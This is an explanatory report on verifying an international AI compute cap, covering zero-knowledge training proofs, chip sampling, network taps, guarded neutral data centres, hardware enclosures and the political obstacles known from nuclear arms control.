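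Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put the overhead of a proof at about 500,000 times the original computation. They compared two published speeds for a 13-billion-parameter model on the same type of chip. zkLLM needed 803 seconds for one proof, which they treated as covering one token, while ordinary software produced 668 tokens a second, and 803 × 668 is about 536,000. They also objected that existing systems did not hide the model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

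The 500,000 overhead figure is a rough estimate for inference, although later work has quoted it for training. The overheads for inference and training could differ a lot. A training step processes many tokens in one pass, which should reduce the proving work per token, but the proof must also cover the backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights.

### An architecture that samples the training run

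In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the high overhead of these proofs comes from how people have built them, not from zero-knowledge methods themselves. In their design, the chips train the model in nearly the usual way and publish hashes of their work, and the developer later proves that randomly chosen pieces were correct. Two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, also prove only random parts of a training run, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

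Before training, the developer writes a specification of one complete training step. It covers the model's layers, the number format, the order of additions, the selection of data and the communication between chips. The developer then publishes

h = H( H(specification) ∥ R(dataset) ∥ R(starting weights) ∥ H(claims) )

where H is a hash function, ∥ means joining the parts end to end, and the claims include the maximum compute. R is a Merkle root, the top of a tree in which each hash covers the two below it. With a Merkle root, the developer can later reveal a single entry and prove that it belongs to the tree without showing the others. The specification stays private, but the compute limit is public.

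An auditor, who would work for the rival state, then picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification, which ties the commitment to real hardware. From then on, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer at every step and add the hashes to a public chain. A device on the network (a physical tap, or a network card with signed software) separately hashes the traffic between servers. Without this separate record, the developer could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never happened.

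The developer learns which parts of the run will be checked only after its record is fixed, so it can't limit its cheating to the unchecked parts. The auditor commits to a random seed before training starts. After the developer publishes the last hash, the auditor signs it, which freezes the chain, and then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer must prove. If the developer can't produce the data for one of them, the auditor rejects the run instead of drawing another sample.

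Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues work through a small example with a two-layer network split between two servers. Suppose the seed selects one entry in the output of the first layer's multiplication. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the step, and feeds the relevant numbers privately into a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof. The program does the following:

1. It checks that the row of inputs and the column of weights match the published Merkle roots.
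2. It multiplies the row by the column, adds up the products, and compares the answer with the committed output.
3. It applies the layer's activation function, a simple rule that here turns negative numbers into zero, and checks this result too.
4. It confirms that the same value appears at the right place in the message that the network device hashed on its way to the second server.

The auditor receives the proof and a pass, but none of the numbers.

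### Proving the arithmetic that the chips performed

Most earlier systems convert a model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. AI chips use floating-point numbers and round as they go, so the result depends on the order of the additions. If a chip rounds to three significant digits and adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

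The June 2026 design splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, and checks the rounding rules with equations in whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 equations, or constraints, for each multiplication and addition. The repeated step must also match the original down to the last bit, so the chips have to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows training.

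Even then, checking every entry of every matrix product would be impractical. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the matrix multiplications in one training step would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. Checking 4,605 random entries of most matrix products, and fewer in the attention layers, reduces this to about 2.6 × 10¹³. If 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance that all 4,605 samples miss them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. A proof for a full step would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000, while a check on a single operation would cost about $12.

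### How the design would enforce a cap

Each step proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ C

The specification fixes the number of operations in each step, so the total doesn't depend on chip-hours, utilisation or number format, which make the hardware formula's result uncertain. The proof fails if the total exceeds the cap.

A state that wanted to understate its compute would have to hide a larger model, extra steps or extra data. Wider layers change the shape of the weight tables, and the mismatch with the specification shows when the developer opens a single weight. Extra layers change the corrections to the weights and add network traffic. Extra steps produce more rounds of communication than the chain has entries. If the state trains on α times the data it declared, a share 1 − 1/α of the steps will use data outside the committed dataset, and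 Q random checks will catch it with probability 1 − α⁻Q. Seven checks therefore have a 99% chance of catching a state that used twice the data it declared, and 49 checks have the same chance of catching one that used 10% more.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that auditing compute alone costs $15,000 to $25,000 a run, compared with $7 million to $14 million for a general audit of 500 to 1,000 full steps. Sampling also suits a cap because exceeding it by a meaningful margin takes many false steps. If 1% of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 will miss them all about four times in 100,000. The same sample would miss a single false step in a run of 100,000 99% of the time, but one step adds too little compute to matter for a cap.

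### Estimates and gaps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim in their title that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training "is possible", but their evidence is a design with cost estimates. They expect the scheme to add roughly 2 to 10% to the cost of training. The largest part comes from forcing the chips to add in a fixed order, which is the only part they measured in full training. On eight H100 chips training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the slowdown grew from 1.6% to 8.2% as the text passages got longer. They extrapolated from this to a model almost 60 times larger that Meta trained on 16,384 chips. The hashing estimate (0.5 to 1.5%) assumes software optimisations they have yet to make, and the proving times assume a speed that they say may be optimistic.

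Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead of proving an entire inference. The June 2026 design's claimed overhead is about five orders of magnitude lower, but that figure is the slowdown for a developer who proves only a small sample of a training run. Most of the reduction comes from sampling, so the design doesn't refute Shavit's judgment about proving long runs in full. It is close to his plan of re-running selected segments, with a proof in place of the computer that both sides trust.

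A deployable proof of concept is estimated to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. That estimate depends on progress on thirteen open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has demonstrated for a full language model. The first goal is to produce this proof for a model with only one million parameters, and failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Hardware faults could also cause an honest state to fail its audit. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B might have 100 to 1,000 undetected errors, each of which could prevent an exact repeat. If these fell in different steps of a 100,000-step run, a sample of 1,000 steps would include one to ten of them on average.

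The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, at a single data centre. It leaves out several common practices:

- Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The specification can't list the operations in advance, because the choice depends on the data.
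- In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so the developer can't commit to a complete dataset beforehand.
- When a run spans several data centres, different parties may control the links between them, and the auditor needs a reliable record from every link.
- Traffic between chips inside one server never reaches the network device.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard all four as additions to the design rather than reasons to rebuild it. For a compute cap, the starting weights may be a more serious gap. The developer commits to them, but the design does not yet prove that they are random. A state could train a model up to the cap, declare the result as the starting weights of a "new" run, and restart the compute count from zero. Shavit described this trick in 2023 and suggested requiring every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces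 from a short seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list proof of the starting weights as a future upgrade.

Supporters of separate proofs have a better-developed answer to the complaint that the proofs expose model architectures. The auditor sees only a hash of the specification and can infer little more than the number of layers and the rough scale. But the public chain would also reveal when a run began, how many steps it had completed and how fast it was going, all of which a government would want to hide from a rival.

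### When one state can't prove the answer alone

A state can write a zero-knowledge proof only if it knows every secret in the statement being proved. Separate proofs are enough for a fixed cap because each state's statement involves only its own secrets. There appears to be no published analysis of when a compute treaty would need more than separate proofs, but the definitions of zero-knowledge proofs and secure two-party computation suggest five cases.

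| Task | A's secret | B's secret | What a joint computation could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce a relative cap | Its total | Its total | Whether the totals are close enough |
| Match chip sales to an inventory | Serial numbers it sold | Serial numbers it holds | How many sold chips are missing |
| Check declared sites | Its data centres | Sites it suspects | How many suspected sites A left out |
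| Choose audits at random | A random number | A random number | The sites or chips to inspect |
| Release proofs together | Its proof | Its proof | Both proofs, or neither |

A relative cap might bar each state from using more than 1.5 times as much compute as the other. If A has used x = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and B has used y = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both comply, because x is below 1.5y (7.5 × 10²⁴) and y is below 1.5x (9 × 10²⁴). But A can't prove that x ≤ 1.5y without knowing y, which B doesn't want to reveal. A joint computation can test both inequalities with about 360 AND gates, roughly twice as many as the fixed cap requires.

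The states could try to use separate proofs by agreeing on a public dividing line. If B proves that its total is at least 4.5 × 10²⁴, and A proves that its own is at most 6.75 × 10²⁴, then A's total is at most 1.5 times B's. However, each state reveals a limit on its total, and the two must first find a line that works without knowing each other's totals.

The joint computation also leaks information. When A sees that both complied, it can work out that B's total is between 4 and 9 × 10²⁴. A dishonest state could narrow the range further by entering a series of false totals. Separate proofs can help prevent this. Each state first proves that a committed total came from its training run, and the joint computation then accepts only the number inside that commitment. Checking a commitment made with SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes about 22,600 AND gates. The two checks would take under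 two seconds at the speed Reinhold and colleagues measured for software exploits.

Comparing lists creates more opportunities for abuse. If B could submit any number of suspected sites, it could submit every large industrial building in A's territory, one at a time, and learn which ones A had declared as data centres. A treaty would have to limit the number of submissions. The result should probably go only to B, to protect B's intelligence sources. Chip sales raise a similar issue, since the seller could add made-up serial numbers to test what else the buyer owns.

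Random audits need a much simpler protocol than a garbled circuit. Each state commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and the XOR of the two determines which sites or chips to inspect. The state that reveals second sees the result first and can quit if it dislikes the choice, a weakness that no two-party protocol can remove completely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for a public beacon instead, an outside source of random numbers that nobody can predict and everyone can check afterwards.

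Under a fixed cap, separate proofs can let a violator without a valid proof learn about its rival. Simultaneous release would prevent this. Each state would enter its finished proof into a joint computation, which would release both proofs only if both were valid. But the two states would again be running a protocol together, and whichever received the other's proof first could stop before handing over its own.

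## The case for physical measurement and a jointly guarded computer

A garbled circuit compares whatever totals the states enter, and a proof about a log is reliable only if the log is accurate. Even the June 2026 design for sampled proofs needs a device on the network to show that the run took place. The Institute for Progress, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, argues that without hardware security, there are many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring. Supporters of physical measurement conclude that the evidence has to come from the hardware. They would then examine the sensitive records on a computer that both states guard, so that the rival gets an answer without seeing the records. Cryptography would still help, with hashes to stop a state from changing its records later and signatures to show which device produced them.

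### Sampling chips and re-running the training

Shavit's 2023 scheme begins on the chip and ends at a neutral computer cluster:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software (its firmware) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights that it holds to the owner's storage. It hashes this snapshot and keeps the hash where the owner can't alter it. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
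2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run: the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints of the whole model. It gives the rival only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its snapshot hashes and look for signs of tampering. A state that won't admit inspectors can ship the chips to a neutral site.
4. For each snapshot, the owner names the transcript that produced it, and the neutral cluster tests the claim.

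At the cluster, the rival enters the hashes and the owner enters the files. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, loads one checkpoint, repeats a set number of training steps, and measures how far the result is from the owner's next checkpoint and the chip's snapshot. Small differences are normal because of hardware noise. Once a transcript has passed, the cluster can calculate any quantity the treaty limits, including total compute. It releases only the verdict. The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, and either a third party or the two states together would guard it.

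The number of inspections depends on the size of the cap. If q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot, the inspectors need

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

chips to catch the run with probability p. Suppose a state owns a million H100s and trains for a month beyond a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, using another 10²⁶. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, that takes about 38,600 chips, or 3.9% of the stock. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one from that month, so q is about 3.7%. Inspecting 62 chips a month gives a 90% chance of catching the run. For a cap of 10²⁴, like the one in the draft international agreement, the same calculation gives about 6,300 chips a month.

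These figures are for runs of twice the cap. The size of the run matters because a snapshot taken before the run reached the cap cannot show a violation. Catching a run of 1.5 times the cap would take about twice as many inspections. Shavit estimates that policing runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

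The transcript is the weakest part of the scheme because nobody has proved that it is hard to forge. A cheat would have to invent a smaller, legal run that ends in the same snapshot, which should be very hard because a snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on everything the model has processed. But researchers have already defeated the closest existing method, proof of learning, and Shavit's version has to withstand a cheat who knows the real run and may use more compute on the forgery than on the training. Shavit presented the scheme as a list of open problems.

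Both states would also have to trust the firmware, but one might suspect the chipmaker of helping the chips' owner switch off the logging. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, so some would need an exemption until inspectors can reliably tell such work apart from AI training.

### Network taps and three machines that distrust each other

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes that two rival states will never trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

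Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore separates recording from examination. Network taps, devices that copy passing traffic, surround a group of AI servers. The taps hash the traffic in batches and send only the hashes to the rival. The rival has to trust the taps, so the owner has to make sure they send nothing else. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the owner an identical copy of the signal, which the owner checks against hashes it recomputes from its own record of the traffic. The owner also runs a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. A second splitter lets the tap confirm the relay hasn't changed the hashes.

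The owner keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of what each stretch of it was. Examination can come much later:

1. The rival chooses hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room at the owner's data centre, over a link that carries light in only one direction.
2. The owner supplies the matching traffic. Failure to produce it counts as failing the check.
3. Three small clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, separately rebuild the files, re-run the computation and apply the agreed rules.
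4. If all three reach the same verdict, it leaves the room through splitters that show it to both states at once. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Fast AI chips are too complicated for even one state to trust fully, so a much simpler device supervises them. The device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the owner's claimed result, so that a sabotaged chip can't simply return it. The device then compares the chips' output with the claimed result itself.

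Each state thus relies on its own machine. Both need to trust only the guards and the components they can physically inspect, such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures. The owner's data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The rival's machine could still leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong answer to block the verdict, so the states would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

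The design is better suited to running finished models than to training them. A few hundred chips can serve a model while exchanging little data with the outside. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or sample its fastest internal links. Cankaya also doubts that a compute cap is enough, because total compute reveals little about what a state trained or how it uses the result. Recording individual computations would let the states check other rules as well.

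Much of the equipment has precedents. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. Rice University researchers built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but it runs on a reprogrammable switch. A treaty would probably need a hardwired version, which nobody has made. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, in software, which would let different machines get identical results. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether splitters work at data-centre speeds. The design for the complete system was still a working draft in mid-2026. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

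### A data centre on neutral ground

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the examination to a third country. Both states would first inspect the owner's data centre and then monitor it continuously. While running, the data centre would produce commitments to its code, data and results. These can come from purpose-built network hardware or from confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that hides a program and its data from the machine's operator and signs a statement of what ran. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that a flaw in one wouldn't ruin the evidence.

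The owner later sends the full records, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. In one version, both states hold keys, so neither can open the records alone in transit. The neutral computers check the records against the commitments, run the rival's tests, report the result to both states and delete the data. The rival can keep its tests secret too, so that the owner can't prepare for them. The data centre acts as the trusted third party in the definition of secure computation.

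In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both states' consent. The host country could still seize the site, so each state might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computer's memory. Cankaya's sealed rooms avoid moving the data, but every data centre needs one, and each is another place where secrets could leak. Using a neutral site means there are fewer places to guard, but each holds more secrets.

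Harack and colleagues think that states could develop and install the network hardware in as little as several months of focused work, while new security features in AI chips would take several years to spread. Construction of the neutral data centre could begin now, but there is no publicly known way to secure it against a capable state, and they say that no civilian AI data centre is believed to offer such protection. They call the success or failure of such a site "a major crux for the future of AI verification". Even with a secure perimeter, an owner might smuggle data out in the last digits of ordinary-looking numbers.

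### A guard beside every chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small secure processor. All data and instructions pass through the processor, which can encrypt them, block them or sign statements about them. If sensors detect someone trying to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and blows microscopic fuses that disable the AI chip. In the later *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), disabling the chip is optional.

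Petrie and colleagues say the processor could enforce a limit on the total FLOP of a training run, among other rules. It could count the operations on its chip and refuse to continue past the limit. Because a large run uses thousands of chips, the processors would have to exchange signed counts and add them up. This design could prevent a violation, while the other designs detect one after it has happened. The model and its data would stay with the owner, and the rival would need to see only signed statements.

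To change the rules, an agreed number of parties, say five out of seven, would have to sign an update. A chip that missed an update for about three months would stop working. This would give the other parties a lot of power over a state's computers, so Petrie and colleagues suggest letting owners return at any time to a permanent minimum rule, such as a limit on cluster size.

Both states must trust the processor, the enclosure and the factories that make them. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs and inspecting the supply chain, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) allows for separate parties to make the processor and the enclosure. Cankaya thinks such shared trust is unrealistic and recommends giving these chips much lower priority.

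In 2024 a prototype was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but it wasn't meant to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but not that it could be secure enough without making AI chips much slower or more expensive. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since commissioned further studies. In one of them, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie conclude that the hardware's most distinctive advantages are in international governance.

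### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues would not rely on any one of these designs. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The fullest version needs redesigned hardware |
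| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Imprecise, and needs a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties can't easily check it |

Analogue sensors come closest to a meter for a compute cap. The state declares what its chips did, and a trusted computer calculates how long that work should have taken and how much power it should have used. If the work seems to have taken longer or used more power than that, the state may have been running something else. Putting a sensor on every chip would require millions of them, while one per server rack would be cheaper but leave more room for undeclared work.

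Baker and colleagues want several layers because a violator will attack the weakest part of the system. Verification has to establish that a state's declarations are true, that the declared work is legal, that known data centres do no secret work, and that no secret data centres exist. Excellent evidence on three of these points is little help if the state can cheat on the fourth. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time, but that rate would rise if one flawed component or bribed supplier could defeat several layers at once.

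The human layers also protect the technical ones, because a state that sabotages monitoring equipment needs people to find the flaw, alter the device and keep quiet. AI development teams also include many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. Automation could shrink those teams. For now, the human layers are the closest to ready, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

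### When the owner attacks the chip

A state that owns a chip can take it to a laboratory and spend months looking for a way to extract its keys or make it sign false statements. Commercial secure processors offer little reassurance. Baker and colleagues report in a 2025 review that researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. They also cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. They doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will be robust. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

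Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's protections, but argues that most physical attacks leave damage that inspectors can find. In the example of the 10²⁶-FLOP violation, the state would have to tamper with about 38,600 chips, and a sample of 62 would include two or three of them on average. Inspection is a good defence against attacks that require opening each chip, but a much weaker one against a software flaw that works on every chip and leaves no mark. Manufacturers can repair some firmware flaws but usually not hardware flaws, and by Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

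Baker and colleagues would move the security functions from the AI chip to separate devices. The chip's designers have to put speed first, whereas a network tap or sensor can be simple, slow and easy to replace. Baker and colleagues concede that dedicated security devices have a poor record too, but think the problem is more manageable in those devices.

Cankaya plans for individual devices to fail by surrounding them with other checks. An attacker who disabled a tap would also have to make it produce hashes that passed later examination, and avoid the guards, sensors and random inspections every time. However, the attacker could practise in secret on a copy of the system. Cankaya also considers it unlikely that anyone will soon build hardware that can resist a capable state without guards, which is a serious problem for sealed enclosures meant to protect themselves.

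### What the room can do that a protocol can't

The main advantage of a guarded room is that its computers can examine more evidence than a secure two-party computation could. A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100,000 steps uses 10²¹ operations per step. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could repeat one step in about 42 minutes. In a secure two-party computation, at Garfinkel's thousandfold slowdown, the same step would take them about a month. The computers in the room can also search the training data or test the finished model, and they can run new tests on old records without a new cryptographic protocol for each test.

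Joint computation requires much less trust because each state runs its own software on its own computers, and its secrets leave only in encrypted form. In the jointly guarded room, the owner's unencrypted weights and data are on machines that the rival chose, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. A state that sends a false total into a joint computation may spoil the answer, but it doesn't get the other side's model. A successful attack on the room could expose both the model and its training data.

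States could also combine the two methods, although no published design appears to do so. The room would check each state's records and issue a signed commitment to its total, and a short joint computation would then compare the totals. This would be useful for a relative cap if the states didn't want the room to handle both sets of records. Under a fixed cap, the joint computation would be unnecessary because the room can report whether each total is within the limit.

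## The case that the main obstacle is political

A garbled circuit, a sampled proof or a guarded room can reduce, but not eliminate, a government's doubt about its rival's training runs. The government still has to decide how much doubt to accept, what to do when the evidence is unclear, and whether it wants an agreement at all. Supporters of the political view think that arms control usually fails over these decisions, and that better cryptography would not make most of them easier.

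### Too little access or too much

Arms races are expensive for both sides, yet states seldom agree to limit weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risks of inspection as well as the fear of secret cheating. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, but states refuse because the inspectors would also see things that could help the rival in a war, such as empty stockpiles or the layout of a base.

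In their model, state B could arm in secret and state A tries to find out. B has no reason to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most A can offer B for complying. λ is the chance that B's secret programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A's monitoring exposes it if it hasn't yet succeeded. G is B's gain from success compared with getting caught, k is the cost of the programme, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the profit B can expect to make from it.

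With S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1 in arbitrary units, and no discounting, monitoring must catch an unfinished attempt at least 37.5% of the time if the programme has a 20% chance of success. If the chance is 30%, the requirement rises to about 71%, so a state needs to watch its rival more closely when the rival could gain from cheating sooner.

That sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, because beyond some point A learns so much about B's weaknesses that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. B foresees this and won't allow that much access. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. If monitoring reveals nothing of military use, there is no maximum, and in the model a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

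Iraq, for example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived in them. The same office hid the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and they might likewise misread a state that broke off a cryptographic protocol.

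Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not agree to limthe size of armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is more encouraging for cryptographers. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. In the second round of talks they proposed access to a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others, which is close to a compliance bit. But the Soviet side also changed its mind for a reason unrelated to sensors. Its political leaders concluded that the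 military was resisting inspections mostly to hide its own incompetence.

Coe and Vaynman mention another way out, a third-party monitor that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. In principle, they write, this "averts the trade-off altogether". In practice, the monitor might be biased or infiltrated by one side's spies. The monitor has the same role as the honest clerk in the definition of secure computation, and a joint computation can fill that role without anyone to bribe or infiltrate. Their theory therefore gives cryptography a larger role than the political view usually allows. However, the protocol only compares the totals, and checking them still requires access to data centres.

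How much that access would reveal depends on what else happens there. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the chances of limiting it. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian facilities. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

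### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no seismologist had worked out either number. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, calls each number a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The two countries had other disagreements, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

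Nancy Gallagher, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, wrote a history of such disputes, *The Politics of Verification*. It covers the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, according to the book distributor Woodslane. Daley concludes from it that instruments limit the range of reasonable opinion but do not determine what counts as "adequate" verification. His example is hiding a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would happen to a state caught trying it.

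A compute cap would invite the same argument. In the example based on Shavit's scheme, inspecting 62 chips a month gave a 90% chance of catching a run at twice a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. By the same formula, a 99% chance requires inspecting about 124 chips a month, and a 99.9% chance about 185. A government still has to choose which level of confidence is enough. An opponent of the treaty can always demand a higher one, and every additional inspection is another opportunity to spy.

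Coe and Vaynman answer histories that put domestic politics first by arguing that hawks can block agreements only because the other side refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them, and that it refuses because of what the monitoring would reveal. If they are right, methods that reveal less should weaken the hawks' case, whereas if Gallagher is right, opponents will move on to another doubt, such as secret data centres or a flaw in the cryptography. The 1963 dispute fits both accounts, since the Soviet Union had reason to fear spies and American opponents had reason to exaggerate the risk of cheating. The missile treaty fits Coe and Vaynman's account better, because it went ahead even though American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

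### How the problems feed each other

Daley argues that these problems form a loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand a higher standard of verification. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this loop, and better monitoring can make agreement harder, because the software that finds a forbidden training run in a mass of data can also find things that nobody agreed to disclose, including in old data that a rival has kept.

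The history only partly supports this. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which improved monitoring, with making some Cold War agreements possible. The missile sensor also improved monitoring, and it eased negotiations instead of raising the demands. Daley can answer that the sensor's output had little other use, whereas AI analysis may extract more from the same records every year. That is plausible, but he has no example yet of a negotiation that failed this way.

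He also has in mind a less demanding agreement than a cap, in which the two states would declare training runs above a threshold and let each other monitor them, but could make them as large as they liked. Even this would appeal only to governments that value advance warning more than secrecy. A state that expected a lasting advantage from getting ahead in AI would have little reason to join, and Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can reward the other's compliance with better terms on other disputes, but only up to what the two save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and a state that expected to win the race might want more.

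Daley's main technical demand is "filterability", meaning that monitoring should separate the compliance answer from everything else it picks up, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but he thinks it doesn't show that a whole treaty regime could withstand a hostile state. He concedes that a carefully defined zero-knowledge protocol can limit what a rival learns from the messages exchanged, as long as the protocol's assumptions hold. That concession doesn't cover what the rival can infer from the answers.

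### How much a yes or no gives away

With a fixed public cap, each run of the protocol reveals at most one bit about a state. Repeating the check on the same committed total reveals nothing more, because the answer can't change. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which is about proving that a person and not a machine wrote a text, reaches the same figure for its own checks. Each decision to accept or reject reveals one bit, and the zero-knowledge proof behind it reveals nothing more. The paper also shows that a check that accepts every honest case and wrongly accepts 5.8% of fakes must reveal at least 0.81 bits, so the leak can't be made much smaller.

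The situation is very different if the threshold can change. Suppose a state's secret total is 11, and its rival knows only that the total is between 0 and 15.

| Question | Answer | Totals still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Is it 7 or less? | No | 8 to 15 |
| Is it 11 or less? | Yes | 8 to 11 |
| Is it 9 or less? | No | 10 or 11 |
| Is it 10 or less? | No | 11 |

Each answer halves the range, so 87 answers recover a number of 87 binary digits exactly. At the speed of the nuclear safeguards prototype, 87 compliance checks would take less than two seconds. An intelligence agency would need fewer, because it has no use for the last digits. If it already knew that the total was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, it could work out the figure to within about 7% from five answers.

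The answers reveal far more about the total when each threshold is chosen after seeing the previous answer. If a treaty fixes three thresholds in advance, say at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the answers show only which of four bands the total falls in. In general, n thresholds fixed in advance divide the possible totals into n + 1 bands, but n thresholds chosen one at a time can divide them into 2ⁿ. With 87 thresholds, choosing them one at a time can reveal the exact total, while fixing them in advance only places it in one of 88 bands.

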